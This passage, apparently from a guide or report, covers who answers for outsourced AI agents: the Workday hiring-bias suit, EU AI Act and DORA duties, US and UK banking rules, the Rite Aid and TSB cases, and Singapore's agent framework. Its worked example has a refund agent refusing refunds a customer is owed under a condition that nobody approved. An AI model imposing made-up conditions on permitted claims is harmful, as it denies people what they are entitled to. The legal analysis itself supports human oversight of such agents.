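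ITPro's *‘The claims in the suit are false’* quotes a Workday spokesperson as saying that customers "maintain full control of their hiring process". That supports Workday's claim that it made no hiring decisions, but it is also evidence of the customer control that an agency relationship requires, and it shifts blame to Workday's own customers. An integrator under pressure may say the same about a retailer that has no practical control, so the retailer has another reason to keep evidence of who could do what.

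The case has moved forward, but the court has not found that anyone discriminated. In May 2025 Lin gave preliminary approval for people with age discrimination claims to join as a group, and more than 15,000 did. In June 2026 she allowed claims under California law to proceed because the applicants alleged that Workday designs, develops and operates the tools from its California headquarters, according to Duane Morris' *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion*. Hoff (2026) reported in *Workers Look To Lock In Sweeping Workday AI Bias Class* that in September the applicants asked her to approve nationwide classes covering race, sex, age and disability, arguing that individual lawsuits would be unrealistically expensive.

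Workday filed its response on 10 November 2026, asking Judge Lin to reject the classes and break up the age group. It calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge", according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). Workday argues that each employer switches on and configures the features itself, so a court would have to examine its role job by job. It also says that applicants reported the same outcomes from 112 employers that used a disputed feature as from nearly 500 that hadn't enabled one. If Lin breaks up the group, its members could still sue individually, according to Infobae's *Demandan a Workday por presunta discriminación de su software de IA* (2026). She will hear both motions on 9 March 2027.

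*Mobley* adds a possible defendant, but employers keep their own duties under the same laws. Its theory may not extend far beyond hiring because it depends on the words "any agent" in those laws, and a customer with a refund claim may have no comparable law to use against an integrator. Chang also distinguishes a vendor that takes part in decisions from one that only supplies a tool. An integrator that delivers the refund agent and leaves is more like a tool supplier, while one that keeps adjusting the rules and running the agent is more like Workday as *Mobley* describes it.

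### Whether blame should follow control

Someone who accepts the legal position may still find it unfair. We don't normally blame people for what they couldn't prevent, and that seems to apply to a retailer that can't see what its agent is doing or stop it. On this view, the integrator deserves the blame because it had control.

But the retailer usually gave that control away. Someone there agreed that only the integrator would be able to stop the agent, perhaps because this was cheaper or quicker, and then let the agent deal with customers. The retailer is to blame for that earlier decision, which it controlled. A small shop with no bargaining power had less choice about the contract, but it could still choose how much authority to give the agent.

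This reply doesn't work if the integrator deceived the retailer. An integrator might know that its connector sometimes loses claims, hide the failed tests and hand over a clean report. If the retailer checked the agent with reasonable care, the integrator deserves nearly all the blame for the defect. But the retailer is still responsible for how it responds once complaints begin. If it ignores them for a month, the hidden defect doesn't excuse the delay.

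Blaming one firm more also doesn't make the other less to blame. Both can be fully to blame, the integrator for hiding the fault and the retailer for never testing the agent.

Even a retailer that did nothing wrong should be the first to pay a customer harmed by its AI agent. The customer had no part in choosing the integrator and can't inspect its work. The retailer chose the integrator, profits from the agent, and can insure against the agent's errors or spread the cost over thousands of sales. It is still free to recover the money from the integrator if the integrator was at fault.

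### One wrongful refusal

A customer's €60 kettle arrives broken, and the retailer's terms promise a refund for goods damaged in delivery. The retailer's AI agent refuses the refund and tells her she needs a report from a repair shop. She pays €25 for one, and the agent refuses again. An engineer at the integrator added the requirement to the agent's instructions after misunderstanding a remark in a workshop, and the manager responsible for refunds never read it.

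The retailer owes the customer the €60 because it promised her a refund. The debt doesn't depend on whether the integrator was careless or whether the retailer chose it well, so the rule on independent contractors is no defence.

Her claim for the €25 is closer to Moffatt's. The retailer's agent gave her false information about the retailer's policy, and she lost money by reasonably relying on it. Here the retailer could at least argue that it took reasonable care, but it would have to explain why nobody had checked the instructions. It would do better to pay her €85 and apologise.

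She would find it harder to sue the integrator. She has no contract with it, and a negligence claim for purely financial loss usually requires the defendant to have assumed some responsibility towards her. A firm she has never heard of can plausibly deny having done so. If the retailer could pass its duty to the integrator, she might be left with no practical claim.

The retailer can then seek only part of its loss from the integrator. It would have owed the €60 even if the agent had worked perfectly, so the engineer's mistake caused only the €25 loss and perhaps 20 minutes of staff time, worth €10 at €30 an hour. That €35 is too little to justify a lawsuit. If the same rule turned away 20 such customers a day for 90 days, the mistake would have caused a loss of €63,000. The retailer would then need the version history to show that the engineer added the rule without approval, and the integrator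 would reply that the manager had three months of complaints in which to notice it.

A regulator might also look into the 1,800 refused refunds, and it would question the retailer. The engineer is to blame for inventing a policy, and the manager is to blame for letting the agent deal with customers without reading its instructions. If the integrator had discovered the mistake in the second week and kept quiet to protect its bonus, it would deserve most of the blame for the later refusals, but the retailer would still owe each of those customers a refund.

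## Rules for outsourced systems in the EU, the US, the UK and Singapore

Court-made liability rules determine who pays after an agent harms someone. Regulators also set duties that companies must meet beforehand, which depend on what the agent does and the company's industry. As of December 2026, financial firms in the EU and the UK have binding duties for systems that outside firms run for them. The EU's AI Act has more specific duties on stopping an AI system, but they cover only high-risk systems and don't apply until December 2027 at the earliest. The US banking agencies' guidance and Singapore's framework for AI agents aren't binding.

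### When the client is the provider under the AI Act

The AI Act puts most of its duties on a system's provider and fewer on its deployer, the company that uses the system under its authority. A company that hires an integrator can be both. Under the definition in Article 3(3), which artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 25* reproduces, a company is a provider if it has a system developed and puts it into service under its own name, even if it wrote none of the system itself. Putting a system into service includes using it in-house.

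Suppose the retailer hires its integrator to build a second agent, which reads job applications, scores the candidates and proposes a shortlist. Because the retailer uses the agent on its own careers site and under its own name, it is both provider and deployer. The integrator is a supplier, even though its engineers wrote all the code. If the integrator instead sold a finished hiring agent under its own brand, it would be the provider and the retailer would be only the deployer.

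These roles can change later. The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25* gives the current text, under which a company becomes the provider of a high-risk system in any of three ways:

- It puts its own name on a high-risk system that is already on the market or in service.
- It substantially modifies such a system, and the system stays high-risk.
- It changes the purpose of an ordinary system so that the system becomes high-risk.

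Article 25 allows a contract to allocate the duties differently for a change of name, but not for a modification or a change of purpose. In all three cases, the original provider must help the new one with documentation, known failure modes and access for testing, unless it has clearly specified that its system is not to be changed into a high-risk one. Integrators have good reason to include that restriction in their standard terms, so the retailer should check for it before using an existing agent for a new purpose.

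It is less clear what counts as the company's own name if the agent is an unbranded internal tool that applicants never see. The contract should record which firm the parties regard as the provider, but an authority could still reach a different conclusion from the facts.

A provider of a high-risk system has to keep technical documentation, run a quality management system, assess whether the system meets the Act's requirements, register it in an EU database and correct or disable it if it doesn't comply. A retailer without technical staff would need the integrator's help with nearly all of this.

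### Classifying the refund agent and the hiring agent

The hiring agent is high-risk under Annex III of the Act. National Law Review lists employment among the annex's high-risk uses, along with education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. The employment entry covers systems that filter applications and evaluate candidates. Article 6 exempts some systems that do only narrow or preparatory tasks, such as booking interview rooms, but not if they profile people. Scoring candidates from their applications is profiling, so the agent would still be high-risk even if a recruiter approved every shortlist.

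The refund agent is almost certainly not high-risk, because deciding ordinary refunds for a shop isn't on the list of high-risk uses. An AI system can also be high-risk if it is a safety component of a regulated product. But the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July, excludes systems used only for purposes such as service efficiency or automation, unless their failure would endanger health and safety.

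The classification could change if the retailer extended the agent's work. If it let the agent decide which customers may pay in instalments, the agent would be assessing their creditworthiness, which is on the list. Using the agent's records to rate the human refund team would fall under the list's employment category. Either step could also make the retailer the provider of a high-risk system. The European Commission has published draft guidelines on where the boundaries lie, according to Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus*.

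Some EU duties already apply to the refund agent. Since August 2026, Article 50 has required providers to make sure people know they are dealing with an AI system, unless that is obvious. If the retailer is the provider, it must do this even though the integrator built the chat window. Article 4 requires providers and deployers to support the AI literacy of their staff and of others who operate AI systems on their behalf, which can include an integrator's engineers. Since the July amendment, companies no longer have to ensure a sufficient level of literacy.

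The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, also applies. An integrator that handles customers' data for the retailer needs a contract under which it follows the retailer's documented instructions, allows audits and deletes or returns the data when the work ends. The retailer can be fined up to €10 million or 2% of its worldwide turnover if it breaches these requirements. It could follow all these rules and still have no stop button for the refund agent.

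### Stopping, oversight, suspension and logs

For the hiring agent, Articles 14, 25 and 26 come closest to requiring operational control:

- Stopping: under Article 14, the provider must design the system so that the people overseeing it can disregard or reverse its output and interrupt it, through a stop button or a similar procedure that brings it to a safe halt.
- Oversight: under Article 26, the deployer must assign this task to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.
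- Suspension: if using the system may put health, safety or fundamental rights at risk, the deployer must inform the provider and the authority without undue delay and suspend use, as Taylor Wessing's *Obligations on deployers* explains.
- Logs: the deployer must keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months, according to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 26*.
- Supply agreement: under Article 25, the provider and its suppliers must agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help the provider needs to comply.

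Suppose a recruiter notices that the hiring agent gives low scores to applicants with career breaks, most of whom are women. The retailer then has reason to think the agent endangers a fundamental right, so it must suspend the agent. If only the integrator can switch the agent off, the retailer can't perform this duty alone.

However, the Act does not require the overseers to be the company's own employees. The retailer might comply by appointing one of the integrator's engineers and giving her written authority, but it would then have nobody to stop the agent if the integrator were unreachable. The Act also doesn't set a time limit for the agent to halt.

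The duty to keep logs has a bigger gap. Article 26(6), as quoted by Blue Note Logic, a site that lists the Act's obligations, requires deployers to keep logs only "to the extent such logs are under their control". The provider's duty has the same limit. If the hiring agent's logs are on the integrator's servers, the retailer could argue that it has nothing to keep. That might avoid a fine for missing logs, but without them the retailer couldn't explain to a rejected applicant what the agent did. Banks would find this harder to argue because, as Mishcon de Reya's *Article 26* shows, their logs become part of the records that financial services law requires.

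The written agreement is the retailer's best way to get those traces. Since July the provision has expressly covered AI models as well as tools, services and components, so a laboratory that supplies the hiring agent's model must also make such an agreement. The exemption for suppliers of free open-source tools does not extend to open-source general-purpose models. The EU's AI Office may publish voluntary template terms. A retailer that needs a contract sooner could start with the table of terms in the contracts section, which covers most of what Article 25 requires.

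### Fines under the AI Act

Breaching these duties can bring a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For smaller companies, the limit is the lower figure. The July amendment extended this to small mid-caps, companies that have just outgrown the EU's definition of a small or medium-sized enterprise. A small mid-cap retailer with a turnover of €100 million could pay at most €3 million, while a large retailer with a turnover of €1 billion could pay up to €30 million.

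The amendment also introduced fines for failing to cooperate or to make the written agreement under Article 25, but these may not apply to every integrator. They apply to "providers and operators", and the Act defines operators as providers, deployers, manufacturers, importers, distributors and authorised representatives. An integrator that only builds components for a client's agent may be none of these. The retailer could then be the only party that could be fined if the integrator refused to sign, so it should get the signature before the build starts.

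Who enforces the Act also depends on who the provider is. National authorities supervise most companies. The AI Office supervises systems built on a general-purpose model if the same corporate group developed both the model and the system, with some exceptions. If the OpenAI Deployment Company built a hiring agent on an OpenAI model and sold it under its own name, the agent would probably fall under the AI Office. But the retailer that used it would still answer to its national authority.

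### The postponed dates

The high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. The amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, which include hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The European Union delayed the duties because technical standards were late and countries had been slow to set up the authorities and assessment procedures.

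A system already in service on the relevant date is exempt until its design changes significantly. If the retailer launches its hiring agent in November 2027 and makes no significant design changes, Articles 14 and 26 don't apply to it in 2028. Systems intended for public authorities have to comply by 2 August 2030, even if their design hasn't changed.

The exemption goes further for standard products. An integrator that has put one unit of a hiring product into service before the date may supply more units of the same type and model afterwards, as long as the design stays the same. A company that buys after the date could therefore legally get an agent without the new safeguards. Agents tailored to each client would be harder to present as the same model.

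The exemption is unlikely to last long for most agents. Companies replace models about once a year, and Annex III systems that get new tools or a new model may well count as significantly changed. But the amendment doesn't define a significant change for this purpose, so it's unclear whether a new model alone is enough. Relying on the exemption is also a poor long-term plan because it gives a retailer a reason to put off useful repairs.

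### The EU's rules for financial firms

The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to banks, insurers, investment firms and most other EU financial firms since 17 January 2025. It covers their computer systems, whether or not these use AI. Under Article 28, a firm that buys technology services must "remain fully responsible" for complying with DORA and financial services law. The firm's management body has ultimate responsibility for technology risk.

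Suppose a bank has an integrator build and run an agent that investigates disputed card payments and sends customers their money back. Under Articles 28 and 30, the bank has to:

1. Assess the integrator before signing and enter the contract in a register that supervisors can inspect.
2. Write down what the integrator does, where it processes data, whether it may subcontract and how the bank gets its data back if the integrator becomes insolvent.
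3. Secure the right to terminate in certain situations, including a serious breach, proven weaknesses in the integrator's security, and an arrangement that prevents the bank's supervisor from doing its job.

If the agent supports a critical or important function, the bank also needs unrestricted rights of access, inspection and audit, for itself and for its supervisor. It must have a documented and sufficiently tested exit plan, and the integrator must keep the service running for a transition period while the bank moves the work elsewhere or in-house. The handover rehearsal described earlier would be a good way to test that plan.

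DORA's rules on leaving a supplier are stronger than its rules on halting an agent. Article 9 requires firms to limit access to what is needed for approved work, and to test and approve changes to their systems. Article 11 requires plans that the firm can activate without delay to contain incidents. DORA has no equivalent of the AI Act's stop procedure, but a bank that can't cut off its own payment agent would struggle to meet the Article 11 duty.

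An integrator that builds the agent, hands it over and leaves may fall outside the supplier rules, since DORA defines technology services as ongoing services. The bank's duties for its own systems still apply. Each member state sets the penalties for financial firms, so there is no single maximum fine, and penalties can extend to managers.

### The US banking agencies' guidance

US bank regulators take a similar position in their advice to banks. In June 2023 the Federal Reserve, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency issued joint guidance on banks' relationships with third parties. Under this guidance, hiring another firm doesn't reduce a bank's responsibility to operate safely and obey the law. The guidance covers planning, choosing a supplier, the contract, monitoring and termination, and the regulators expect banks to take more care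 with critical activities.

Much of the guidance matches DORA. Banks should consider negotiating rights to audit the supplier, get information from it, control its subcontractors and terminate the contract at reasonable cost. When planning for the end of a relationship, they should think about whether to transfer the work, bring it in-house or stop it, and about the supplier's remaining connections and access to their systems. The point about connections and access is the closest the guidance comes to the revocation procedure for a departing integrator.

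The difference is in legal force. A bank doesn't break the law by leaving out a term the guidance recommends, but an examiner may treat poor control of a supplier as an unsafe practice, and the agencies can respond with orders and fines. They can also examine some services at the supplier itself, as though the bank were performing them.

The agencies published a companion guide for small community banks in May 2024, but it didn't replace the 2023 text. They can revise or withdraw guidance without an act of Congress, so a bank should check the current version with its regulator before signing a contract. The guidance doesn't apply to retailers.

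### TSB's failed migration

A British case that did not involve AI shows what can happen when a financial firm relies on a supplier's assurance. In April 2018 the bank TSB moved its customers' accounts to a new computer platform. SABIS, a technology company owned by TSB's Spanish parent, Banco Sabadell, built and ran the platform, and depended on many other suppliers to do so.

The data moved successfully, but the platform failed as soon as customers started using it. The failures affected all of TSB's branches and a significant proportion of its 5.2 million customers, who had trouble with online, telephone and branch banking. TSB didn't return to normal until December 2018 and paid £32.7 million in redress.

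In December 2022 two regulators fined TSB, which held the licence and owed the duties to customers, a total of £48.65 million. The Financial Conduct Authority imposed £29.75 million and the Prudential Regulation Authority £18.9 million, after a 30% discount because TSB settled. In their final notices, the regulators criticised how TSB had planned and governed the migration and managed the risks of outsourcing to SABIS.

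In April 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority also fined TSB's former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620 after a 30% discount. The regulator found that he hadn't taken reasonable steps to make sure TSB supervised the outsourcing properly. In particular, TSB hadn't adequately reassessed SABIS's ability and capacity during the project, or obtained enough assurance that SABIS was ready to run the platform.

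TSB relied on what its supplier, SABIS, told it about a system, and SABIS was wrong, as happened with Irregular's test environments. TSB probably relied on SABIS more readily because the two had the same owner. That didn't excuse the bank, and a bank that hires an unrelated integrator would have even less reason to accept a readiness letter without checking it.

Under UK rules, a financial firm remains responsible for the functions it outsources and must keep enough expertise to supervise the important ones. In a supervisory statement on outsourcing, in effect since March 2022, the Prudential Regulation Authority expects banks to secure access and audit rights and to plan for a "stressed exit", in which a supplier fails or becomes insolvent. Such a plan prepares a bank for the sudden loss of an integrator better than a plan for an orderly handover does, but it deals more with keeping services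 running than with stopping them. The regulators can impose fines with no fixed upper limit, including on senior managers personally.

The UK has no equivalent of the EU's AI Act, so a British retailer's refund agent comes mainly under ordinary consumer and data protection law. Since April 2025, the Competition and Markets Authority has been able to fine a trader up to 10% of its worldwide turnover for breaking consumer law, without first going to court. A retailer whose agent invents refund conditions could face such a fine, even if an outside integrator wrote the agent's instructions.

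### Rite Aid's facial recognition

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against companies in most industries if they treat consumers unfairly. In December 2023 it brought a case against Rite Aid, a pharmacy chain that had used facial recognition bought from two outside vendors in hundreds of stores between 2012 and 2020. When a camera matched a shopper's face to a database of suspected shoplifters, staff got an alert and might follow the shopper, search them or tell them to leave.

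According to the FTC's complaint, the system produced thousands of false matches. In five days it generated more than 900 alerts for a single person in the database, at over 130 stores from New York to Seattle. Staff stopped and searched an 11-year-old girl because of a false match. False alerts were more likely at stores in mostly Black and Asian communities.

The FTC accused Rite Aid of failing to test the technology's accuracy before using it, monitor its errors afterwards, keep poor images out of the database and train staff properly. One vendor's contract had expressly declined to promise that the product was accurate. That disclaimer limited what Rite Aid could claim from the vendor, and the FTC also treated it as evidence that Rite Aid should have done its own tests. A retailer that signs a contract containing an integrator's standard disclaimer should expect a regulator to treat it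 the same way.

Rite Aid settled, and the order banned it from using facial recognition for security or surveillance for five years. It also had to delete the images and any algorithms it had developed from them, and tell outside firms that had received this material to delete it too. If Rite Aid later uses another automated biometric system for security, it must test and monitor the system, and stop using it if it can't control the risks to consumers. The order imposed these duties to verify and interrupt only after the harm had occurred.

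The settlement included no fine. The FTC generally can't impose one for a first offence of unfair treatment, although breaching the order could lead to penalties. No court decided whether the FTC's claims were correct, and Rite Aid said it disagreed with them and had ended the programme more than three years earlier. The case also concerned a system that alerted people and didn't act by itself. If the FTC applied the same reasoning to the refund agent, it would probably ask how often the agent was wrong, whether the retailer knew, and what the retailer did about the errors.

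### Singapore's framework for AI agents

Singapore's government has written the most specific advice about agents from outside firms. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), is now in version 1.5, published in May and updated in June after feedback from more than 60 companies. It is voluntary and has no penalties. It covers companies that build their own agents and those that buy them, and states that organisations deploying agents remain accountable for what the agents do.

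IMDA treats an outside supplier as a separate risk factor. It says a company assessing an agent should consider how far it can see and control what the supplier provides, as well as how sensitive the data is and whether the agent's actions can be reversed. The same refund agent is therefore a higher risk if its integrator doesn't share the traces.

IMDA recommends that the company then make its contracts with suppliers clear on security, performance and data protection, and reconsider the project if gaps remain. The company should also ask suppliers for technical features, such as credentials with narrow permissions, a separate identity for each agent and logs of tool calls. If a supplier can't provide them, the company should look for another solution, build its own or give the agent less to do.

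The advice covers all four powers:

- Revoke: a central system should issue and track every agent's identity, and the company should remove identities it no longer needs. Permissions should be narrow, limited in time and not transferable.
- Change: a model update, a new tool or a change in the business should trigger a review, with lighter checks for small edits to prompts.
- Interrupt: the company should have ways to take a faulty agent offline and a fallback for its work. If the people who approve its actions are unreachable, the system should refuse the action by default.
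- Verify: the company should log the agent's steps and make sure that nobody can delete the records of a failure.

IMDA also prefers fixed technical limits to instructions in a prompt, for the reasons the refund tests showed. It warns that people may forget how to do a job that an agent has taken over, and recommends giving them enough training and practice to do it by hand when the agent fails.

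Some of IMDA's case studies describe strict limits on suppliers. By default, the drug company MSD restricts agents that come with outside software to that software. GovTech, the Singapore government's technology agency, gave coding agents to its own employees first and plans to extend them to other agencies, then to outside vendors and contractors. The software company X0PA requires human approval for shortlists and final selection in hiring. The organisations describe their own practices, and IMDA doesn't report independent tests of how well they worked.

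The framework is voluntary, but other laws still bind companies in Singapore. Under the Personal Data Protection Act, an organisation has the same duties for personal data that a contractor processes on its behalf as for data it processes itself. If the refund agent leaked customers' addresses, the retailer couldn't defend itself by saying that IMDA's framework is voluntary.

### The four powers compared

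The table compares what each set of rules requires or recommends. The AI Act column covers only high-risk systems, and the three middle columns cover banks and, in the EU and the UK, other financial firms.

| | EU AI Act | DORA | US bank guidance | UK financial rules | Singapore's framework |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revoke | No specific rule on credentials | Limit access to what approved work needs | Plan for the supplier's access when the relationship ends | Plan for an exit, including a sudden one | Separate identities and time-limited permissions |
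| Change | Overseers can override outputs; the provider corrects faults | Test and approve changes | Monitor the supplier and its performance | Keep the expertise to supervise | Review model, tool and business changes |
| Interrupt | A stop procedure, and suspension if there is a risk | Plans for containing incidents | Rights to terminate | Continuity and exit plans | Take the agent offline, with a fallback |
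| Verify | Logs for at least six months, if under the company's control | Access, inspection and audit | Audit and information rights | Access, audit and information rights | Logs of tool calls that nobody can delete |
| Who must act | Provider and deployer | The financial firm | The bank | The firm and its senior managers | The deploying organisation |
| Penalty | Up to €15 million or 3% of turnover | Set by each member state | None for ignoring the guidance itself | Fines with no fixed limit, also for individuals | None |
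| Status in December 2026 | Applies from 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 | In force | Not binding | In force, partly as supervisory expectations | Voluntary |

Binding rules give the most detail on verification and exit, which banks needed long before they had agents. They give less detail on revoking a single agent's credentials or lowering its limits within minutes. The time limits in financial rules are mostly for restoring a service. A bank also needs to know how fast it can stop a faulty payment agent, and it could meet a four-hour restoration target without ever having measured how long stopping one takes.

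Singapore's recommendations are the most specific about agents, so a company operating in several of these places could use them as its technical checklist and base its contracts on DORA's terms. It would still have to check the details for each country. For the refund agent, the retailer would follow most of the checklist by choice, because no regime in the table requires a shop to be able to stop such an agent.
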